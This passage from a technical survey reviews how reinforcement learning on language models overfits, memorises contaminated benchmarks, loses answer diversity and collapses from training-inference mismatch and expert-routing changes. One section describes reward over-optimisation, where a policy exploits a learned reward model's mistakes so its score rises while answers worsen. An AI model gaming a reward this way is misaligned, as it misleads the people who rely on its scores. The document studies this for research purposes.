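| 72 | 60.7 | 61.7 |

Larger models also improved faster per problem. If L is the share of held-out problems that a model gets wrong and D is the number of training problems it has seen, the results roughly follow

ln L = −k·ln D + E

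where k and E depend on the model's size. Doubling D multiplies the error by 2^(−k). For base models, k was 0.007 at 0.5 billion parameters and 0.074 at 14 billion, so doubling the data cut the error by about 0.5% in the smaller model and 5% in the larger one.

Increasing model size helps less beyond 32 billion parameters, most clearly in the instruct models. They gained 10.2 points between 14 and 32 billion parameters but only 2.7 between 32 and 72 billion, though both steps multiply the parameters by about 2.3. Tan and colleagues fitted k with a curve that approaches a limit, and the same kind of curve fitted Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters.

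These results show no sign that larger models overfit more, but they don't isolate the effect of size. As Tan and colleagues acknowledge, the larger models had far more computation in pretraining and started reinforcement learning with higher scores. The curves also measure how quickly a model learns from fresh problems, rather than how it performs after a long run on a small set, because they follow each model through its training and a small D means an early stage of a run.

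Training on mathematics barely changed scores in programming and science, but on 200 logic puzzles the largest models got worse during training, particularly the 14-billion-parameter ones. Tan and colleagues suggest that intensive training on mathematics interfered with other kinds of reasoning. The decline appeared mainly in large models, but it isn't overfitting to a small sample, because the same models kept improving on new mathematics problems. The puzzles come from a different source than the training problems, as the levels with a moved coin did in CoinRun.

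### Repeating the same problems

In a separate test of repetition, Tan and colleagues fixed the total number of training samples and drew them from smaller and smaller sets of problems. With 50,000 samples in total, for example, 25 repeats would mean 2,000 different problems and 100 repeats would mean 500. Each set had the same mix of difficulties, and every pass went from easy problems to hard ones. Up to 25 repeats did not significantly harm the held-out score, but 100 repeats produced clear signs of overfitting.

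The reported runs used a base model and an instruct model, both with 7 billion parameters. They show that a model of this size can tolerate a lot of repetition, but not whether a larger one would tolerate more or less.

In pretraining, larger models tolerate less. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) trained eight models of 14 million to 2 billion parameters on the same 1 billion tokens, over and over. The loss was lowest after 15.3 passes for the model with 127 million parameters and after 3.6 passes for the largest. Beyond that point, larger models also deteriorated faster, while the three smallest showed no clear deterioration within 64 passes. For the five models from 127 million parameters upwards, the best number of passes was roughly

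4.5·(U/N)^0.51

where U is the number of different tokens and N the number of parameters, so doubling the model's size reduces it by about 30%. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also found that repetition costs more in larger models and with smaller datasets, and that each extra pass does more damage than the one before. This is the pattern that the memorisation view predicts.

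The pretraining result may not carry over to RLVR, which gives the model less fixed text to memorise. In pretraining, every pass trains the model to predict the same sequence of tokens. In RLVR, the problem repeats, but the model writes new answers each time, and the grader only marks each answer right or wrong.

However, this can't be the whole explanation. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models to imitate fixed examples of step-by-step reasoning. With the same number of updates, many passes over a small set could work better than one pass over a much larger set. This training was supervised, so part of the tolerance for repetition may come from starting with a pretrained model.

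### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a single problem, filling each batch with 128 copies of it and having the model write eight answers to each copy. One of the problems they tried asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. Before training, their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, could already reliably do every step except the final cube root.

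Training on a single geometry problem raised this model's average over six mathematics tests from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% after training on 1,209 problems. The model's accuracy on the single problem levelled off within 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising. With the geometry problem, the average rose by another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

The model eventually overfit. After about 1,400 steps and 1.4 million answers on the sail problem, its reasoning on that problem turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with correct calculations, but its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate. So a language model can overfit badly to its training problem without doing worse on other problems, at least for a while.

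Much of the improvement didn't depend on the content of the problem, though. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward and kept only a bonus for varied output, the model's score on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, still rose from 36.0% to 63.4% in 20 steps. With the reward and the sail problem, the best score was about 74%. They attribute part of the gains to better answer formatting, both when training on single problems and when training on the full set. They also chose the best checkpoints by their test scores, which inflates the results slightly and hides any decline later in training.

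The experiments included larger models but did not isolate the effect of size. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sail problem alone raised its average from 22.4% to 40.2%, and training it on the full set of 1,209 problems raised it to 42.8%. The corresponding scores for the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PPO were 33.8% and 35.4%. With one problem instead of the full set, the larger model therefore scored 2.6 points lower and the smaller one 1.6 points lower. This is weak evidence for an effect of size, because the two gaps differ by only one point and the models were trained with different algorithms.

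Later work supports the claim that a few problems can be enough. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improved scores in physics, chemistry and biology. The choice of problems matters as well as their number. In *Learning from Less* (2026), training was severely unstable on 100 easy counting problems but stable on 100 problems of mixed difficulty.

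### Test problems the model has already seen

All these results depend on the test problems being new to the model, but a model pretrained on much of the public web may have already seen them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models the first 60% of each test problem's text and letting them continue it.

| Model | Rest of the MATH-500 problem reproduced exactly | Same for LiveMathBench |
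|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% |

LiveMathBench is a newer test, so its problems are unlikely to be in the pretraining data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only part of each question. The two Qwen models are the same size, so the difference between them comes from their pretraining data, not their capacity.

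Benchmark contamination can be mistaken for generalisation. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its MATH-500 score rose, although such rewards contain no information about mathematics. Llama's score didn't improve. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards produced steady gains on these problems, random rewards produced no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly damaged the model. They conclude that reinforcement learning with random rewards had mainly helped Qwen to recall memorised answers.

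Formatting is probably part of the explanation too. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, a standard wrapper around each question, greatly lowered the scores of Qwen's base models before training. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score it had without the template.

This weakens the single-problem result. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on the sail problem raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's average score by only 1.5 points, compared with 17.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Contamination could also exaggerate the benefit of size, if larger Qwen models memorised more public problems in pretraining. Tan and colleagues' results for Llama 3 are somewhat reassuring, because the Llama model that Wu and colleagues tested had memorised much less.

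### Why some models memorise a few problems

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) come closest to varying model size and the number of problems together. They trained Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on sets of 8 to 2,048 problems. For each model, they kept only problems that it solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so every problem could provide a learning signal at the start.

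The table shows the results of training on eight mathematics problems. Gains are in percentage points, measured when the training reward had reached 99% of its maximum. The science test contains difficult problems in a field the models did not train on.

| Model | Steps to reach that point | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on the science test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 7.0 |
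| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 3.9 |

The Llama model learned to solve its eight training problems fastest but generalised least to other problems. It needed at least 512 problems to generalise well, while the Qwen models did nearly as well on mathematics with eight problems as with 2,048. Llama also reached similar training rewards no matter how many recorded solutions Rahman and colleagues replaced with wrong ones, which suggests that it was memorising the errors, much as the maze agents memorised random rewards. Its reasoning often did not support its final answers, even when they were correct.

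Size is unlikely to explain the difference between the Llama model and the two smaller Qwen models in the table. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B have the same architecture, yet the model with extra mathematical pretraining took longer to reach its maximum reward and gained more on the science test. Qwen models also needed more data when the problems were about graphs, which are rare in pretraining text. Rahman and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model further pretraining on mathematics, followed by supervised training on worked reasoning. With the same number of parameters, it then generalised in conditions where it had failed before.

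Their experiment doesn't settle how model size affects overfitting. They ran most of it on models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and used those with 7 and 8 billion mainly to check that the findings held. Because they filtered the problems separately for each model, models of different sizes did not train on exactly the same set. A cleaner test would train several sizes from one model family on the same sets of 8 to 2,048 problems until the reward levelled off, then measure all of them on newly written problems.

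### Loss of diversity

Most of these studies score a model by Pass@1, which allows one answer per problem. If the model solves a problem with probability p at each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Average Pass@1 can rise even when a model loses the ability to solve some problems. Suppose a model solves problem A 60% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Its average Pass@1 is 31%, and its average Pass@256 is above 99%, because 256 attempts almost always include a correct answer to B. After further training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average Pass@1 has risen to 45%, but its average Pass@256 has fallen to 50%.

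In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs, or complete passes, on about 7,500 competition problems from the MATH training set. Training and validation scores rose together for the first five epochs. After that, the success rate on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while Pass@1 on MATH-500 stayed at around 72%. On two harder tests, average Pass@1 barely changed between epochs 5 and 20 (37.3% to 37.7%), but average Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

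The growing gap between training and validation scores fits the usual definition of overfitting, and Pass@256 on held-out problems itself fell. Contamination can't easily explain that decline, because one of the two harder tests was MinervaMath, and Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost none of the MinervaMath problems when given 60% of their text.

Chen and colleagues blame updates on problems that the model can already solve. By the end of training, the model answered 64% of its training problems correctly in at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16% at the start. Further updates on such problems can hardly increase the number of problems the model can solve, but they keep concentrating probability on the answers it already favours. The same thing happens to Pass@256 much earlier. A single correct answer in eight suggests p = 1/8, and 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶ is 1 for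 all practical purposes. (One success can be luck, so the method they propose gives such problems a small weight instead of none.)

This mechanism doesn't depend on having few problems, since a model could lose diversity on an endless supply of problems it already knows how to solve. Chen and colleagues used one training set and one run per method, so they don't show that more problems would prevent the loss. Stopping early, as they advise, does help. With another training method, stopping after five epochs instead of 20 raised Pass@256 on MinervaMath from 77.9% to 79.4%, though it lowered Pass@1 from 38.9% to 36.0%.

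There is little evidence on whether larger models lose more diversity. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) counted the different ways a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved each problem, and found fewer after RLVR in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the worst case, the number of programming problems it solved in more than one way fell from 73 to 22 out of 128. The same pattern appeared at other model sizes. Greater diversity does not guarantee better generalisation, since Rahman and colleagues' Llama models kept more varied outputs than the Qwen models but generalised worse.

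### Whether the model can solve fewer problems

Researchers disagree about what the fall in Pass@256 means. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that RLVR makes a model more reliable on problems the base model could already solve, but doesn't enable it to solve new ones. If the base model solves more problems than the trained model when both get hundreds of attempts, the trained model seems to have learned nothing new from reinforcement learning.

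Chen and colleagues reply that a net decline can hide real gains. They followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and some of these became solvable during training, although the model stopped solving a larger number of others. Some of these changes are due to chance. If a model's true ability stays the same and the two sets of 256 attempts contain one success between them, that success has a 50% chance of falling in the later set. The probability that all the successes fall in the later set drops below 5% only when there are at least five.

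The results of their second experiment are harder to attribute to noise in individual problems. They updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts. GRPO provides no training signal on these problems, so they used a method that still makes the sampled wrong answers less probable, which shifts probability towards answers the model has not tried. On the harder tests, this raised Pass@256 above the base model's level, while updating only on problems with more successes lowered it.

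*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) provides evidence that the losses are real too. Its model solved 91 of 150 problems at step 50 of training, with 320 attempts at each. By step 275 it could no longer solve 33 of them and had gained no new ones. It still solved none of the 33 when given 2,048 attempts at each, while 64 attempts were enough to solve every one of 33 comparison problems that it had continued to solve. So standard RLVR can make some problems practically unsolvable for a model. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this comes from the choice of updates rather than an unavoidable limit of reinforcement learning.

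### Policy size and learned rewards

When no program can check the answers, developers often train a reward model on human preferences and use its score as the reward. The policy can then exploit the reward model's mistakes, so that its score keeps rising while its answers get worse. This problem, called over-optimisation, resembles overfitting, but the limited sample is the set of human comparisons used to train the reward model, so giving the policy more training problems would not fix it.

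*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found little evidence that a larger policy exploits these mistakes sooner. It compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters trained against the same small reward model, using a separate "gold" model to measure true quality. The larger policy gained less from training, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the starting model. The gap between the reward model's score and the true score was also nearly the same for both. This was a brief comparison of only two sizes.

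The formula from that line of work, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives it, is

R(d) = d·(α − β·ln d)

where R is the true reward and d is the square root of the KL divergence. R rises, peaks at ln d = α/β − 1 and then falls. The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data, and the size of the policy doesn't appear. The 2024 paper studied methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and found that smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as the length of an answer. That is the opposite of what the capacity argument would suggest.

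*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also puts the limit in the preference data. It finds that the achievable improvement grows roughly with

√( min(log M, K) )

where M is the number of human comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. Once K exceeds log M, moving the policy further brings no benefit. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises that ceiling by only about 41%.

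In the experiments with language-model judges in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the largest policy began to decline after fewer training steps than a smaller one. This may not conflict with the 2022 comparison, which measured KL divergence rather than steps. If the larger policy moved further with each step, it could start exploiting the judge's weaknesses after fewer steps but at the same KL divergence as the smaller one.

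## Why reinforcement learning becomes unstable in very large language models

Language models trained by reinforcement learning memorise answers and lose diversity gradually, over many passes through the training problems, but training can also fail suddenly. The reward rises for a hundred steps or more, then drops sharply and may never recover. Scores on the training problems and on new ones fall together, which suggests a fault in the updates rather than overfitting. Very large models have a reputation for collapsing, but they also differ from small ones in design, answer length and training methods, so size alone may not explain the collapses.

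### Signs of collapse

A falling reward often comes with a rising gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient across all the weights). The norm should shrink as a model fits its training problems, because there is less left to correct. But when Yaxiang Zhang, Yingru Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model in *Beyond Precision*, the norm grew, and validation accuracy collapsed around step 300. They infer that noise had come to dominate the gradient.

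The entropy of the model's token choices can fall too low or rise too high. If it vanishes, the model writes nearly the same answer every time, which leaves GRPO without a learning signal. If it explodes, the answers turn into random text. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, describes entropy explosions accompanied by surges in the gradient norm. But a slow decline in entropy is normal. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) saw one in all their experiments. Two of their runs had nearly identical entropy curves but scored quite differently on other tests.

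Answer length can be an earlier warning sign. In Yaxiang Zhang and colleagues' runs, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000 or 4,000 at around step 100, long before the collapse. Khatri and colleagues found that training typically became unstable once 10 to 15% of answers reached the length limit.

### Two programs with slightly different probabilities

During reinforcement learning, a language model usually runs in two programs. An inference engine generates the answers quickly, and a training engine processes them again to compute the gradient. Both use the same weights and should give each token the same probability. But computers round their results, so the probabilities can differ if the two engines do the calculations in a different order.

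Most training uses a 16-bit number format called BF16, which has no value between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 twice therefore gives 1, because each sum rounds back down. But adding the two small numbers first and then adding 1 gives 1.0078. FP16, another 16-bit format, has steps of about 0.001 just above 1, and both orders give 1.0059. However, FP16 has a narrower range, so small gradients can round to zero unless the program scales them up during the calculation.

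The resulting differences in probability are usually tiny but occasionally large. *LongCat-Next* describes tokens to which the inference engine gave a probability above 0.4 and the training engine only about 0.01, while the two engines' probabilities for other tokens in the same answer differed by about 0.001. A single token with such a large difference was sometimes enough to make training collapse.

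The policy gradient assumes that the answers come from the policy being trained. If they come from a slightly different one, each answer y needs an importance weight,

w(y) = π(y) / μ(y)

where π(y) is the training engine's probability for the whole answer and μ(y) is the inference engine's. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so differences in log-probability add up. Suppose the training engine's log-probability is higher by 0.001 per token on average. For a single token the ratio is 1.001, but over 4,000 tokens the differences add up to 4 and the weight is e⁴, or about 55. PPO's usual limit of 0.2 on each token's ratio would not react to a drift of this size.

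This example assumes the differences lean in one direction. If they were independent and equally likely to be +0.001 or −0.001, they would mostly cancel, and the weight would typically be within about 7% of 1.

Yaxiang Zhang and colleagues prove that the error in the gradient is at most C·T², where T is the answer's length in tokens and C depends on the mismatch per token and the size of each token's gradient. This limit rises ninefold when answers grow from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, though the actual error could be much smaller.

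### Training without the mismatch

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested whether these small differences can cause a collapse by themselves. It compared vLLM, a standard inference engine, with its own engine, VeXact, which does the same arithmetic in the same order as the training engine, so their probabilities match exactly. The experiments used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method without clipping, and made one update per batch, so every update used fresh answers.

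With the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the vLLM run improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its validation reward fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the training reward reached 0.753 and the validation reward reached 0.534. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters was also unstable with vLLM and much more stable with VeXact.

The smaller model also collapsed under GRPO with vLLM. Its training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93, and two more seeds supported the same conclusion. The measured KL divergence between the old and new policies looked normal for the first 700 steps of the failing run, so the problem would not have been caught by this common check.

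Part of the instability comes from updates that move token probabilities in the wrong direction. In the first ten steps of one test, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the opposite direction to their advantages with vLLM, compared with none with VeXact.

Yaxiang Zhang and colleagues found that the mismatch grew during training along with the gradient norm, and argue that it is therefore more than a fixed rounding error. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept the mismatch small but slowed learning. They instead propose starting at the normal rate and halving it repeatedly after answers suddenly become longer, which stabilised models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their results are compatible with the VeXact experiments, since large updates could move the weights to a region where rounding errors have more effect.

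### Matched precision and truncated weights

VeXact's fixed order of calculation makes it slower. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, propose the simpler remedy of using FP16 in both engines. They tested it by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that the model could solve in 20 to 80% of its attempts. Because the model could solve every problem some of the time, a sound method should bring its accuracy on this training set close to 100%.

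With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. With FP16, training accuracy reached about 99%, and the differences between algorithms almost disappeared. FP16 also made training more stable for Qwen3-30B-A3B and faster for a dense model with 14 billion parameters. (A dense model uses all its weights for every token.)

The alternative is to keep BF16 and correct the gradient with importance weights. A weight of 55 would let one answer dominate a batch, so truncated importance sampling replaces w with min(w, C), where C is a limit such as 2 or 3. In Qi and colleagues' test, applying this to each token raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but training still collapsed. A stricter version gives each answer a single weight and discards the answer if that weight exceeds C. With this version, training remained stable and reached 95% on the training problems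 and 34% on AIME 2024, compared with 99% and 39% for FP16. AIME scores are noisy, so the five-point difference is less convincing than the difference in stability.

Results from other experiments differ on how much each correction helps. In Yaxiang Zhang and colleagues' runs, truncating token weights was the only correction of this kind that prevented collapse, and they report that higher precision was not enough. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, truncating token weights while rejecting badly mismatched answers came close to VeXact's results. Reducing the mismatch may therefore only postpone collapse in some settings, and whether it prevents collapse probably depends on the length of the run and the size of the updates.

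### Changing experts

Many of the largest language models have a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and uses only the few with the highest scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token. But if two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the scores can replace one with the other and noticeably alter the layer's output.

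An update can change which experts the model uses. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that one update to a 48-layer model changed about 10% of the experts used for the same answer. Rounding can also change the choice of experts. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the training and inference engines with identical weights and found that about 10% of routers chose different experts. For 94% of tokens, this happened in at least one layer.

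Their remedy, routing replay, records which experts the inference engine used for each token and makes the training engine use the same ones. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B models for 180 steps on mathematics problems. The table gives the best average score on four tests and the step at which training collapsed.

| Starting model | Updates per batch | Method | Best score | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
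| Fine-tuned | 8 | GRPO | 48.8 | Step 120 |
| Fine-tuned | 8 | GSPO | 66.8 | None |
| Fine-tuned | 8 | GRPO with routing replay | 68.1 | None |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | GRPO | 62.2 | Step 60 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | GRPO with truncated weights | 66.2 | Step 105 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | GRPO with routing replay | 71.8 | None |
| Base | 1 | GRPO | 61.7 | Step 105 |
| Base | 1 | GRPO with truncated weights | 69.2 | None |
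| Base | 1 | GRPO with routing replay | 70.7 | None |

Routing replay prevented collapse in all three settings. Its 1.5-point lead over truncated weights on the base model could easily be noise. The runs with one update per batch also used three times the learning rate, so their earlier collapse doesn't show that fewer updates are riskier.

GSPO, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer,

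s(y) = ( π_new(y) / π_old(y) )^(1/T)

where T is the number of tokens. If an update multiplies the probability of a 4,000-token answer by 55, then s is 1.001. Their upper limit is 1.0004, so the objective stops rewarding any further increase for that answer, whereas GRPO's token limits would let the update continue. In their experiment on a Qwen3-30B-A3B model, GSPO trained stably without routing replay, and GRPO needed replay to converge properly.

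GSPO may work mainly because of this tighter clipping. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025), removing the importance weights left a model's learning curves mostly unchanged, as long as the clipping remained. Several of Khatri and colleagues' GSPO runs still diverged. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint restored stable training for their 8-billion-parameter model but not for the larger Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 experts.

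Reports from 2026 also vary on how much routing replay helps. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls it the most important change for stability that is specific to mixture-of-experts models. In *Relax* (2026), replay reduced the mismatch by about 38% on Qwen3-30B-A3B but left the reward curves unchanged, which makes sense if those runs were not close to collapse. Replay can also introduce its own error, because the recorded experts may not be the ones the current router would choose. *Router Drift Control* (2026) analyses this error.

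### Stale answers

Some answers take much longer to generate than others, and many processors would be idle if every batch waited for its longest answer. In asynchronous training, some processors therefore keep generating answers while others update the model. When an answer reaches the trainer, the policy that generated it may be several updates old. If each update shifted the average log-probability per token by 0.0001 in the same direction, ten updates would produce the 55-fold ratio in the earlier example.

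Moderate delays seem manageable. Khatri and colleagues let the trainer run up to a fixed number of updates ahead of the generators, and limits of four and eight worked equally well. They sent new weights to the generators immediately, even in the middle of an answer. Their method reached a given score with less computation than the usual method of collecting a large batch and making eight updates on it.

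Stale answers and rounding errors may need different remedies. Marek and Ryabinin, cited in the VeXact paper, found that PPO's clipping helps with stale answers but fails when the two engines compute different probabilities. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on training software, warns that routing replay may have little effect in asynchronous training, where the probabilities differ for many other reasons. However, *Stale but Stable* (2026) combined replay with GSPO and recorded scores of 34.0 with a delay of one update and 33.1 with a delay of eight. It does not claim to identify a single cause of instability.

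### Choices that keep long runs stable

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to find out which training choices hold up in long runs. They describe a stable run by a curve that links the pass rate R on held-out problems to the computation C spent:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the amount of compute the model needs to make half of its eventual gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. For the standard 8-billion-parameter run, A was 0.61, C_mid was 2,542 GPU-hours and B was 1.92, so the model would make 79% of its eventual gain by twice C_mid. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

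The starting method, similar to GRPO, became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Calculating the model's final layer in 32-bit precision delayed the instability to about 6,000 GPU-hours and raised the estimated performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Training using a loss with truncated importance weights remained stable for about 7,000 GPU-hours. The final recipe combined these changes with several others, including removing problems that the model already solves at least 90% of the time. Three runs of this recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other.

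Removing one component at a time from the final recipe barely changed the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues still recommend keeping every component, because one that seems redundant in one setting can matter in another. For example, the 32-bit final layer made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model under the final recipe but improved Scout.

### Overfitting or faulty updates

In experiments by Yaxiang Zhang and colleagues, training on fewer problems delayed these collapses, whereas overfitting should have brought them on sooner. With the full set of about 13,000 problems and 64 problems per step, the model collapsed at step 300, after about one and a half passes through the set. With a quarter of the problems, it had made about six passes by step 300 and collapsed only after that. With only 2.5% of them, it was still improving after 300 steps, or nearly 60 passes.

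Some collapses probably happened before the model had seen any problem twice. Ma and colleagues drew from about 100,000 problems and trained on 256 per step, so the run that collapsed at step 60 had trained on only 15,360. They skipped problems that the model always or never solved, but the run would have finished a full pass only if they had skipped about 85% of the problems drawn. Even two passes would be far fewer than the 25 repeats that did no significant harm in Tan and colleagues' experiments.

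The VeXact runs are stronger evidence because they kept the training problems the same and changed only the arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues also report that switching to different problems or going back to an earlier checkpoint often failed to rescue a collapsed run, which memorising particular problems would not explain.

A small training set could still contribute to instability indirectly. As a model learns to solve its training problems, the useful part of the gradient shrinks and noise makes up more of what remains. To separate the two causes, experimenters could train one group of models on newly generated problems that never repeat and another on a small fixed set, each with and without the mismatch. If the mismatch alone causes the collapse, both groups should collapse only when it is present. If overfitting also contributes, the models trained on the fixed set should do worse on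 new problems than the other group, even without the mismatch.

### Whether the number of parameters is to blame

These failures partly resemble PPO's collapse in Henderson and colleagues' small robot tasks, where updates moved a large policy network much further than a small one. In both cases, the policy moves further than its data can support, even with each action's ratio clipped, and the training score falls. In the robot tasks, however, the data came from exactly the policy that the first update changed. A language model's data can differ slightly from that policy's before any update, and the error can build up over thousands of tokens.

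Parameter count alone does not explain the language-model failures well, since dense models with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters also collapsed. Ma and colleagues' measurements suggest that routing is a better explanation. The KL divergence between the two engines was 0.00154 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 0.00064 for a dense model with 8 billion parameters. Routing replay left the parameter count unchanged but reduced the divergence for Qwen3-30B-A3B to 0.00075, removing almost 90% of the difference between the two models.

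With a good training recipe, a larger model can be easier to train. Fewer than 2% of Scout's answers reached the length limit throughout training, while the 8-billion-parameter model stayed below 5% for most of its run. Scout also surpassed the smaller model's score with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation. However, Scout's failed GSPO runs suggest that a larger model may be harder to recover once training has gone wrong. The two models also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Isolating it would require dense models of several sizes from one family, trained with the same precision, answer lengths and delays, and with a learning rate tuned for each size.
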